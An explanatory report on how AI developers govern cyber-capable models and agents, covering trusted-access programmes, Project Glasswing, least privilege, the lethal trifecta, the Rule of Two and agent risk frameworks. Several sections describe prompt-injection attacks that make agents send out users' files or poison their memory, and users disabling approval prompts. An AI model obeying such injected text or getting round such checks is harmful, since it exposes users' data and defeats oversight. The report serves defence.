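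In April, OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It justified this in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) by arguing that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wanted objective criteria that it could apply to large and small organisations alike. It also added higher tiers of access. Users in the highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer requests than the ordinary GPT-5.4 and could analyse compiled programs without their source code.

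OpenAI trained the model that followed in May, GPT-5.5-Cyber, mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more skilled. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which a user asked for a demonstration attack on a published flaw. The standard GPT-5.5 refused or offered a way to detect the flaw. The version for approved defenders wrote the demonstration but would not try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote it and ran it against a live test server.

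Since August, OpenAI has offered two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders its general models without the usual cyber filters, and Daybreak Red adds the specialised models. Many defenders had been struggling with high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Removing the filters did little for the most advanced requests, because the general model of the time still declined them by itself. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how many of these requests each version completed:

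| Model and access | Advanced security requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

To join, users verify their identity, sign legal declarations and accept monitoring and limits on what they may do. Since September, individuals have also had to use hardware security keys, which make it much harder to take over an account with a stolen password.

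These checks are much less effective when OpenAI cannot see how its models are used. OpenAI has agreed not to keep some business customers' data, and others use its models through another company's platform, where OpenAI knows less about who is asking and why. In April, OpenAI warned that it might restrict access to the permissive models in both cases.

GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is the latest specialised model. OpenAI rates it Critical, as it does GPT-6 Astra, the model it is based on. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model wrote working attacks for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same scaffold. It also found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity, and Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after getting the reports. For now only selected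 Daybreak Red customers can use the model, but OpenAI plans to give all of them access.

### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic initially limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new general-purpose model, to a small group. It announced on 7 April 2026 that it would not release the model to the public. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic feared that attackers would soon have models this capable, and it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs.

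The launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) were the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the device and chip makers Apple, Broadcom and NVIDIA, the network and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Ee and Kraprayoon think this closely matches the small group of major defenders they proposed in 2025.

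The first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Human reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated serious, and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Repairs were slower, and maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

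Anthropic then widened access in stages. By early June, more than 200 companies and governments had access (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). In August, Anthropic added the successor model, Mythos 5, to its code-scanning product and set up a $35 million fund for open-source security (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). In October, it opened three access tiers to applicants and began moving the Glasswing members into the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

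| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though demand has made it longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

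An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence such as an accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. All tiers prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage.

In the terms of the 2025 framework, Anthropic began near Deny by Default and OpenAI near Manage Access, but they have since become much more alike. Anthropic now takes applications, and OpenAI first offered its newest cyber model to a selected group. Anthropic also no longer withholds its strongest model entirely from the public. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, but only verified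 organisations can use Mythos.

### Trusted users can still do harm

An identity check establishes who opened an account, but it cannot rule out that an employee will turn to crime, that a thief will take over the account, or that a testing firm will accept a job from someone who doesn't own the target. Accounts with few restrictions are also the ones most worth stealing. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks of misuse and misalignment.

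The risk of approving a criminal grows as a programme expands to help more defenders, even if the developer checks every applicant equally well. If one approved user in 1,000 were a criminal, a programme with 50 users would probably include none, and one with 10,000 would include about ten.

Developers can reply that approving users is only the first control. Anthropic requires in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also caps the number of users in its higher tiers and generally keeps data from everyone in the programme to look for misuse. A criminal who has handed over a passport and uses a monitored account takes a much larger risk than an anonymous criminal. This should deter many people, although it would do little to deter an intelligence service using someone else's account.

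Monitoring has a drawback for honest users, because a company may not want an AI developer to hold a record of secrets such as its unrepaired security flaws. Anthropic allows some organisations to use the programme internally without data retention, and plans to let eligible ones store the data in cloud systems they control. But if nobody at the AI company can read the record, the assurance depends largely on the customer's own controls.

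Trusting the user also doesn't prevent an agent from being hijacked or going too far on its own. Although Daybreak customers have passed OpenAI's checks, OpenAI still advises them to run security agents in isolated environments, away from the open internet and sensitive production systems, and to specify which systems the agents may touch.

### Who gets left out

Ee and Kraprayoon observe that the first Glasswing members were mostly large American firms. Hospitals, utilities and port authorities often hold sensitive data or run essential services, yet they struggle to pay for security staff. Until now, many have been safe partly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Cheap AI attacks could end that protection, leaving them exposed without access to the new AI tools.

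Choosing who gets access first also gives AI companies commercial power. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios. A security company with the best model can offer its customers something that an excluded competitor cannot. OpenAI's preference for objective criteria partly addresses this problem, and Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be the ideal home for large security projects of this kind.

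Small organisations can benefit without applying for access themselves. OpenAI lets companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike build its models into the products and services they sell. Anthropic lets approved firms do security work for customers who receive only the results. It has also started free, regular scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to operators of critical infrastructure. In these arrangements, as with the maintainer in the model above, one capable defender protects many who lack the skill or money to protect themselves.

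The benefits of giving defenders access first do not reach everyone. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that security vendors have little commercial reason to design products for small organisations with old and unusual equipment. Early access might bring a hospital a better virus scanner, but the hospital might still have nobody who can update the computer that runs its heart monitors.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

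When a developer restricts access to a model, outsiders have less evidence about it. The public had to rely heavily on Anthropic's word that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release, and Anthropic stood to gain from that claim. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026), a prominent writer on security, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. Schneier also thought something was wrong with the data, because maintainers had patched so few of the flaws, and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details.

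The complaint about details is stronger than the denial. The UK's AI Security Institute, an outside body with no model to sell, had its own access to Mythos Preview and found it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. But this result covers only two simulations, and outsiders could not use it to check the count of 10,000 flaws.

Keeping an unrepaired flaw secret is reasonable because publishing it would help attackers. As a partial solution, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the details of each flaw. Once a fix is available and Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had written those details by the time it published the hash. But the hashes cannot show how many flaws Anthropic missed, or whether a cheaper public model would have found the flaws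 it found, so restricted access still needs independent testers who can compare models.

### A head start that defenders can use

Ee and Kraprayoon use the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread. Restricting access can lengthen the buffer, but this helps only if defenders finish useful work in the extra time. Suppose the buffer lasts eight months, which is roughly how long they estimate open-weight models have tended to lag behind the best models. If a water company spends two months finding the money for a new security agent, four fitting it to its control systems and three installing the repairs the agent recommends, the company will finish a month after attackers have caught up.

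The buffer also has drawbacks. It delays useful products, makes developers' claims harder to verify and divides organisations into those with access and those without. Ee and Kraprayoon compare a badly used buffer to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for two years but ended in many deaths because too few vulnerable people had good vaccines. They want governments to support a three-part programme like Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and distribute Covid vaccines quickly.

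Triage means deciding whom to help first. Ee and Kraprayoon would start with energy, water, transport and communications, and with the software and security products that many sectors share. They would also consider how long a service takes to recover. A power grid with good fail-safes may be running again within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days.

Translation means turning a capable model into a tool that works in a particular place. A hospital cannot let an agent experiment on equipment that is keeping patients alive. National laboratories could provide "digital twins", working simulations of such systems, where developers and operators could test and improve tools. An American health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on automated tools to find and repair flaws in hospitals, and one of its teams is building simulations of whole hospitals. Governments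 could also promise to buy tools that meet a stated standard, which would give companies a reason to make them.

Distribution means getting the tools into use. Ee and Kraprayoon propose sending engineers to work alongside operators and perhaps creating a national service programme to train people to help organisations that can't compete for such staff. They would extend this help to allied countries, because foreign utilities with the same problems as American ones would also need more than access to the tools.

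Ee and Kraprayoon also want developers to choose capabilities that favour defence, such as writing patches, sorting reports of flaws and keeping track of an organisation's equipment. A developer could train its models for this work instead of concentrating on finding more flaws. Vetting would then matter less, because a stolen tool for listing a hospital's computers is less dangerous than a stolen tool for breaking into them.

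These proposals answer the objection in principle, but they need public money, skilled people and quick government decisions. The first months of Glasswing suggest that access alone is not enough. In *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, which announced the free scans and visiting engineers, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### What the coding agent's developer should do

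On this view, the developer should first ask how capable the agent is and who would use each new feature to protect other people. If the agent is not very good at attacking, the developer can offer network access, memory and long runs to everyone, and focus on helping important defenders adopt them.

If the agent is very skilled, most customers should keep the sandbox and the approval requests for now. Maintainers of widely used software could get long unsupervised runs first, so that the agent can search their own code overnight. Verified security teams could get network access to systems they have permission to test, but OpenAI's advice to its Daybreak customers is a reason not to give even these teams access to the whole internet. The developer could offer lasting memory first to customers who use hardware security keys, because a stolen account is more valuable if the agent remembers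 the customer's unrepaired flaws.

Restricting early access to verified defenders is harder to justify for ordinary features than for a specialised hacking model. A programmer should not have to prove their identity just to have an agent remember what it learned a few days earlier. The developer can reduce the problem by asking for verification only when a customer wants a risky combination of features, such as long runs with both network access and fewer refusals on security work.

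Some defenders who need the agent will fail the checks. A small water company may have no security staff and no safe place to run it. The developer could use its own computers to scan the company's software and send back a report with suggested repairs, but someone would still have to go and help install them.

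## The case for limiting what an agent can do

Capability thresholds and identity checks don't stop a malicious web page from hijacking an agent, or the agent from deleting the wrong folder. People who favour limits therefore start by giving the agent only the tools, permissions and data its task needs.

The principle of least privilege, which predates AI agents, is that programs and users should have only the permissions they need to do their jobs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975. For example, a program that prints payslips needs to read the payroll but not change it. Without permission to change it, the program cannot raise anyone's salary, even if it has a bug, a thief takes it over or a dishonest clerk misuses it.

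One limit can protect against misuse, hijacking and error, and the developer doesn't have to predict which of them will happen. A terminal with no network connection cannot send files to a stranger, whatever text the model receives or commands it generates. An outsider can test this by trying to connect, which is far easier than testing how a model responds to every possible web page. A developer that grants too few permissions can add more later, but it can't undo a theft of files that excess permissions allowed.

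### Least privilege for an agent

The developer of a payslip program knows in advance what it will have to do, but an agent's task depends on what the user asks for. The same coding agent may correct a spelling mistake and later reorganise a database. A developer who sets permissions once for the whole product has to allow enough access for the most demanding task, which is far more than the agent needs for simple ones.

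Permissions work better when they are set for each task. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* advises users to enable only the apps they need for the current task and to avoid requests like "Check my email and handle everything". Such a request sets no limit on the task, so least privilege cannot rule out any permission.

An agent with wide permissions is at risk even if its model has been trained to ignore malicious instructions, because an attacker can try many times. Models have become much better at ignoring these instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of the attacks that an automated system sent it directly in chat. But at that rate, 1,000 independent attempts give an attacker a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰). The attacks also succeeded more often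 when they arrived through tools and outside content, which is how they would reach a coding agent.

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* also concludes from experience that systems should limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks fraudsters play on people, so filters cannot catch them all.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

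An agent's capabilities should be checked in combination, because some that are harmless alone are dangerous together. In June 2025 Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", described a "lethal trifecta" of three things an agent might have: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can put instructions on a web page, wait for the agent to read them, and have it send back the user's files. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

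Such thefts are possible in widely used products. UT Austin teaching slides cite EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out files. According to the slides, every attack of this type pairs an untrusted source with a "dangerous sink", such as a terminal or network connection, through which the agent can change or disclose something.

The trifecta is easy to complete by accident. Suppose a company's reviewers let an agent read internal documents in March, browse the web in May and send email in July. Each request looks reasonable, and a reviewer who considers only the new tool will approve email in July, even though combining it with the other two makes theft possible.

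Meta turned the idea into a design rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", in October 2025. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If the task needs all three properties, the agent should not run unless a person approves its actions or there is some other reliable check. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as sending information, so the rule also covers an attacker who wants to destroy a database rather than read it.

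For the coding agent, the rule gives different answers depending on what the agent works on and what it can reach.

| Version of the coding agent | Untrusted content | Private data | Can act or send data out | May run unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, on a customer's private code | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reads saved copies of web pages, on private code, with all changes held for review | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
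| Open network, on public code, with no passwords | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open network, on private code | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Open network access is the most consequential of the developer's three decisions because it adds two properties at once, letting the agent read anyone's web page and send data to anyone's server. Most customers want help with private code, which would give the agent the third property. The rule would then forbid the hours of unsupervised running that the developer also wants to offer. The "No" in the first row also understates the risk, since private code usually includes packages that strangers wrote.

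Lasting memory weakens the rule's boundary between sessions, even though it adds none of the three properties by itself. Meta lets a developer start a fresh session that contains nothing from the last one. An agent with lasting memory might read a malicious page on Monday, save a note based on it, and act on the note on Thursday in a session that appears to contain only trusted material. The developer would have to treat any memory that came from untrusted content as untrusted.

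Willison welcomed the rule but objected that an agent that reads untrusted content and has the power to act can do harm even without private data. For example, an attacker who hijacked the agent in the third row would find nothing to steal but could still use it to attack someone else's server. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and this agent still needs a limit on which servers it can reach.

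Another approach is to restrict the order in which an agent does things. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) recommends a paper by 11 researchers who describe several ways to do this. In one, the agent must fix its list of actions before it reads anything from outside. A malicious page can then corrupt the contents of a report but cannot add an action, such as emailing the report to a stranger. The researchers acknowledge that their designs prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". A coding agent, for example, often cannot plan this way because it has to read an error message before choosing its next step.

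### GovTech Singapore's risk register

A large organisation may run hundreds of agents and cannot commission a security study of each. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) offers a standard procedure, the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency.

The framework divides an agentic system into components, design and capabilities. Components are the model, tools, instructions and memory that make up a single agent. Design covers how the agents in a system work together, what each may access, and how people monitor them. Capabilities are the actions the system can take on its own, such as running code, searching the internet or making payments.

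Khoo and colleagues prefer to assess capabilities rather than individual tools because dozens of products can search the web, and one connection to a code-hosting site may allow both reading and writing. Rules for each product would soon go out of date. An organisation can instead write one set of rules for internet access and apply it to every agent that has it.

For each element, the organisation considers how it could fail. The agent may perform badly, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool may malfunction. The organisation then identifies the resulting harm, or hazard. The framework lists four security hazards, including data breaches and stolen privileges, and five safety hazards, including illegal activity and danger to users. The organisation records plausible combinations of element, failure and hazard in a risk register. To keep the register manageable, the framework suggests including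 only risks supported by research or real incidents.

One entry in the draft register concerns prompt injection through malicious websites. It combines an element (internet and search access), a failure (manipulation by an outsider), and any of the listed hazards. For a hypothetical research agent that searches the web and writes reports, Khoo and colleagues rate the impact 4 out of 5 because a manipulated agent could cause harm beyond the system. They rate the likelihood 5 out of 5 because attackers have done this in practice and need no special access. The imaginary company in their example acts on risks that score at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so it has to address this one.

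The register then suggests controls for this entry, which are a filter that looks for injected instructions, a step that cleans web content before it reaches the model, and a search service that returns structured results instead of raw pages. Controls come in three levels. An organisation must adopt those at Level 0, should adopt or adapt those at Level 1, and should consider those at Level 2 for high-risk systems. One Level 0 control that applies directly to the coding agent is to run agent-written code only in an isolated environment, with network access blocked by default.

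Finally, the organisation assesses the residual risk, the risk that remains after the controls. For example, a filter trained on past attacks may miss a new one. If the residual risk is too high, the organisation has to add controls, such as removing the agent's internet access.

The procedure leaves the research agent with 10 risks to manage. A second hypothetical agent, which builds web apps for people who cannot program, has 25. This is partly because it has additional capabilities, such as running code and managing files, and partly because its imaginary owner is more cautious and acts on risks with a likelihood as low as 3.

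Khoo and colleagues mention combinations of capabilities as a common kind of residual risk, to look for after choosing controls for each capability separately. That seems the wrong order for an agent with open network access and private code, since the main danger comes from having both. An organisation could fix this by applying the Rule of Two first, then using the register for the agents that pass.

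### The TrustX scores

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, take a more numerical approach. (GovTech's unrelated framework has the same abbreviation.) An assessor gives an agent 1, 2 or 3 points on each of twelve dimensions, including autonomy, persistence of memory, reversibility of actions, and the number of ways data can leave. The agent's highest score determines its risk tier (1 is low, 2 is medium and 3 is high), so a single 3 puts it in the high tier whatever its average.

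For example, Liu and colleagues give a typical tool-using agent 3 for system reach, because it connects to other companies' services, and 3 for data egress, because those services give data several ways out. It scores 1 for control over other agents and 2 on the remaining nine dimensions, for a total of 25 and an average of 2.08. The two 3s put it in the high tier. If both were 2s, its average would be 1.92 and it would be in the medium tier.

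The total score has little effect on a system's tier. A decision-support system that only gives advice scores 17, but it is in the high tier because it may use regulated data such as medical records. An agent that scored 2 on every dimension would total 24 and be in the medium tier. Liu and colleagues intend this because they think no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property, and an average would hide the high-risk one.

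The rule is good at catching a single serious danger but poor at distinguishing between high-risk agents. Suppose the coding agent now scores no more than 2 on anything. Open network access would raise its system reach to 3, lasting memory would raise its persistence to 3, and hours without supervision would raise its autonomy to 3. Any one of these would put it in the high tier. Adding the other two would make the agent much more dangerous without changing its tier, so the tier gives a developer who has accepted one no reason to refuse the others.

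The scores also depend heavily on the assessor, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. For example, they describe commerce agents as systems that carry out purchases and payments, yet give them 1 for action authority, a score meant for agents that only read or advise. A score of 3, which the scale reserves for full authority to carry out transactions, would move the commerce agent from the medium tier to the high tier, where controls include outside validation, continuous monitoring and perhaps approval by the company's board.

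### What OpenAI withheld from ChatGPT agent

OpenAI faced these decisions when it launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* lists the agent's tools as two web browsers, a terminal, direct API access, and connections to users' own apps. The agent could read untrusted pages, open private files and take actions, so it had all three parts of the lethal trifecta. OpenAI warned that prompt injection could do more damage than in its earlier products because this agent had more tools available at once.

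OpenAI responded with several limits. It switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that attackers could not use the agent to steal what ChatGPT remembered about the user. The terminal could use the network only to fetch images and certain datasets, such as official government statistics. The agent had to ask for confirmation before actions with outside effects, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. In sensitive places such as an email or bank account, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user stopped paying attention or left the conversation. The confirmations and watch mode are close to what Meta's rule, published three months later, requires of an agent with all three properties.

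OpenAI tested how often the model resisted malicious instructions without the product's other protections, and the results help explain why the company wanted these limits. Operator, the earlier browsing agent, came in two versions built on different models.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3) | Operator (4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions in the visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
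| Protecting data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Refusing to fetch private data and send it out | 67% | 75% | 58% |

ChatGPT agent was better than both versions of Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions, but worse than the newer version at protecting data. In the hardest test, a third of the attacks succeeded. That test's examples were deliberately difficult, so the rate in ordinary use was surely lower, but a model with these scores is poorly suited to protecting everything a user has ever told ChatGPT. On a test with a text-only browser, the model resisted 99.5% of attacks.

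The agent asked for confirmation more reliably before the most serious actions. Overall, it asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, though OpenAI thinks flaws in the test make that figure too low. It asked at least 99.9% of the time before financial transactions, permission changes and high-stakes messages.

OpenAI also treated the agent as High in biology under its Preparedness Framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Earlier models had come close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together cross it. Tools accounted for part of the improvement. SecureBio, an outside testing group, found the agent about as capable as o3 on questions that needed little searching, but on ten hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, the agent answered four correctly and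 o3 averaged 1.5. The same tools added less risk in cybersecurity, where the agent performed much like o3 and stayed below High.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left users to set some of the limits on ChatGPT agent. PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT agent* reports that he advised them to give it only "the minimum access required".

### Which limits OpenAI relaxed

At launch, OpenAI said it might revisit watch mode, the terminal restrictions and the decision to switch off memory. It has since retired ChatGPT agent in favour of ChatGPT Work, so the changes have to be traced across products. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* lists stored memories among the things the agent could access but also records that memory was off at launch, so it is unclear whether OpenAI ever turned memory on for that product. Later products do have memory. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release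 notes*, these include "dots", always-on agents introduced in September 2026 that keep working between conversations.

ChatGPT Work's browser started with tighter limits than its predecessor and then lost some of them. At launch, according to an early version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it could not sign in to websites or make payments, and it stopped if a task required either. A later version of the page says the browser can sign in, stay signed in for future tasks and continue after the user has closed the computer. Watch mode was meant to prevent some of this. OpenAI kept the confirmations for payments and other actions that are hard to undo.

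New safeguards partly explain the change. Passwords now go straight to the remote browser without the model seeing them, a second model checks sign-in pages for fraud, and by default the browser asks before visiting a new website. OpenAI's most detailed reasoning is in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), which addresses the risk that an agent will leak a secret by including it in a web address. A short list of trusted sites would not fully prevent this, because a trusted site may redirect the agent elsewhere. It would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. OpenAI lets the agent open an address automatically only if an independent index has already found that exact address on the public web. An address that is already public is unlikely to contain one user's secrets.

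Demand was probably the other reason. Soon after the 2025 launch, Isa Fulford of OpenAI said in the Sequoia Capital interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that memory would be very important for agents, and that they should eventually do things without the user having to ask.

OpenAI relaxed the limits without having solved prompt injection. Its *Elevated Risk labels* concedes that some network features carry risks that "aren't yet fully addressed by the industry's safety and security mitigations". One of these features gives network access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The customer decides whether to turn it on, a choice that closely resembles the coding agent's first decision. SecurityBrief Asia reports that the settings page marks this access as an "Elevated Risk" and explains when it is appropriate.

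Users who want stricter limits can turn on Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes as unnecessary for most people. The mode restricts browsing to saved copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network, and it switches off agent mode. But it does not affect memory or Codex's network access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*.

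### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argue for stricter limits, on the grounds that risks to people increase with every bit of control that users hand over. They describe five levels of agent. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level the model chooses between steps, at the third it calls tools, and at the fourth it decides how long to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs new code.

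Mitchell and colleagues accept that autonomy brings benefits such as speed and convenience, but think agents that remain partly under human control can provide many of them. They argue that the last step to full autonomy adds less benefit and removes the person who might notice a mistake. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People found that the report was wrong by comparing it with other warning systems, but a fully autonomous system might have had no one to make that comparison.

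The definition arguably covers too much. The coding agent already writes and runs new code, inside a sandbox and with a programmer's approval, and few people would call it intolerable. Mitchell and colleagues mainly worry about agents that can go beyond the constraints people have set. On that reading, their argument supports keeping the sandbox more than it supports stopping the agent from writing code.

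Human control may also protect less than it seems to. OpenAI's worry about people clicking through warnings applies equally to a programmer who approves 200 commands an afternoon. Defenders of Mitchell's position can answer that the agent should therefore be allowed to do less, so that it needs fewer approvals and each gets proper attention. That answer is persuasive, but it means that most of the protection comes from least privilege and little from the human approver.

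A third reply accepts that full autonomy is dangerous but opposes banning it. Liu and colleagues automatically put fully autonomous agents in the high tier but allow them under rigorous controls. This approach suits a company monitoring its own warehouse software better than it suits a weapon. Mitchell's case is strongest for systems like weapons, where a single error may be irreversible. A general ban is hard to justify for a coding agent whose work a person can inspect and undo the next morning, because the possible loss is much smaller.

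### What limits miss and what they cost

GovTech's register widens the range of harms an assessor considers, and TrustX scores twelve kinds of exposure, but neither records how a capability helps defenders. A maintainer's agent that needs network access to test a security fix gets the same score as a marketing agent that needs it to look up slogans. Liu and colleagues do discuss benefits in general, citing speech-recognition software in Britain's National Health Service. Hospitals adopted it despite its high-risk features, and it has made clinical work more efficient. They argue that early controls will lead to better innovation in the long run. That may be true, but it does not help an organisation decide whether a particular benefit is worth the risk.

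The organisation could close this gap fairly easily by recording, beside each risk, which protective work the capability makes possible and whether a narrower permission would be enough. The maintainer may need to reach only one test server, in which case least privilege would barely hinder the work. If the work does need wide access, the record at least shows what protective work a refusal would prevent.

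Malicious users are a harder problem for this view. The Rule of Two treats the user's instructions as trustworthy. A criminal who directs an agent at someone else's server may give it no untrusted content and no private data, only the power to act. That agent has just one of the three properties, so it passes. OpenAI made a similar division in its launch safeguards. It used the limits on memory and the terminal against prompt injection, but against users with harmful requests it relied mainly on training the model to refuse, on watch mode and on enforcing its usage policies.

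Withholding a capability has an advantage over policing users because the limit applies to every account. *ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards*, a critique of the launch, questions whether banning people works, since they can open several accounts. Cutting off the agent's network access would restrict all of them. But a determined criminal can still have the agent write an attack program offline, then copy it to another computer and run it there. This adds only a few minutes of work for the criminal, while honest programmers lose the feature every day.

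Limiting an agent can make it much less useful. Live Science's *OpenAI's ChatGPT agent can control your PC to do tasks* reports that ChatGPT agent scored 41.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, compared with 20.3% for o3 without tools. The two models differ in more than their tools, but ChatGPT agent also did much better than a version of itself without a browser and computer. People who find an agent too restricted may try to get around the restrictions. Liu and colleagues list "YOLO" modes, in which a coding agent skips its permission requests, among the risks of such agents. If an agent asks for approval too often, its users may therefore switch approval off.

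### Setting the coding agent's permissions

On this view, the coding agent's developer should grant network access, memory and long runs by degrees. Most programmers who ask for open network access want documentation and software packages. The developer can provide saved copies of both, so the agent doesn't need to contact a stranger's server. A customer who wants to test against a live service can name that service and approve the connection. The developer would allow open network access only in sessions that involve public code and no passwords, and even then would block the agent from scanning or attacking other people's systems.

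Developers can also limit what an agent stores in long-term memory. The agent needs to remember how a customer's program is organised, but seldom the text of a web page. GovTech's draft controls include restricting which categories of information an agent may write to memory and recording the source of every change. That record lets the developer delete everything that came from a page it later finds to be malicious. The developer should also keep each customer's memory separate and never store passwords in it.

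Long runs are much safer when the agent has no open connection and cannot make its changes final. It can work all night on a copy of the code, run its tests in the sandbox and leave the result for the programmer to review in the morning. This gives the customer most of what they asked for without anyone having to approve commands overnight. These limits do not suit a defender who has to respond to an attack during the night, because the agent would need to disconnect machines or change live settings. The developer could grant that customer a few specific, reversible actions in advance and leave everything else until someone is awake.

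## The case for wide release

Thresholds, identity checks and permission limits apply only to people who use a developer's own product. A criminal whom OpenAI or Anthropic turns away can download an open-weight model, connect it to a free scaffold, and give it whatever tools, memory and running time it needs. Supporters of wide release conclude that restrictions mostly burden people who obey them, and they want new agent capabilities to reach nearly everyone quickly.

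Supporters of wide release also distrust restricted access because it requires a company to decide which hospitals, researchers and countries may use the best defences. OpenAI has itself questioned whether anyone should decide that centrally. Outsiders struggle to check claims about a model they cannot use, but they can download an open-weight model and rerun the tests.

Companies that publish or host open models are among the main advocates of wide release. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a similar defensive argument from Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who says the systems that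 stop one attack can stop millions more. Both companies benefit commercially from openness, much as OpenAI and Anthropic benefit from selling access.

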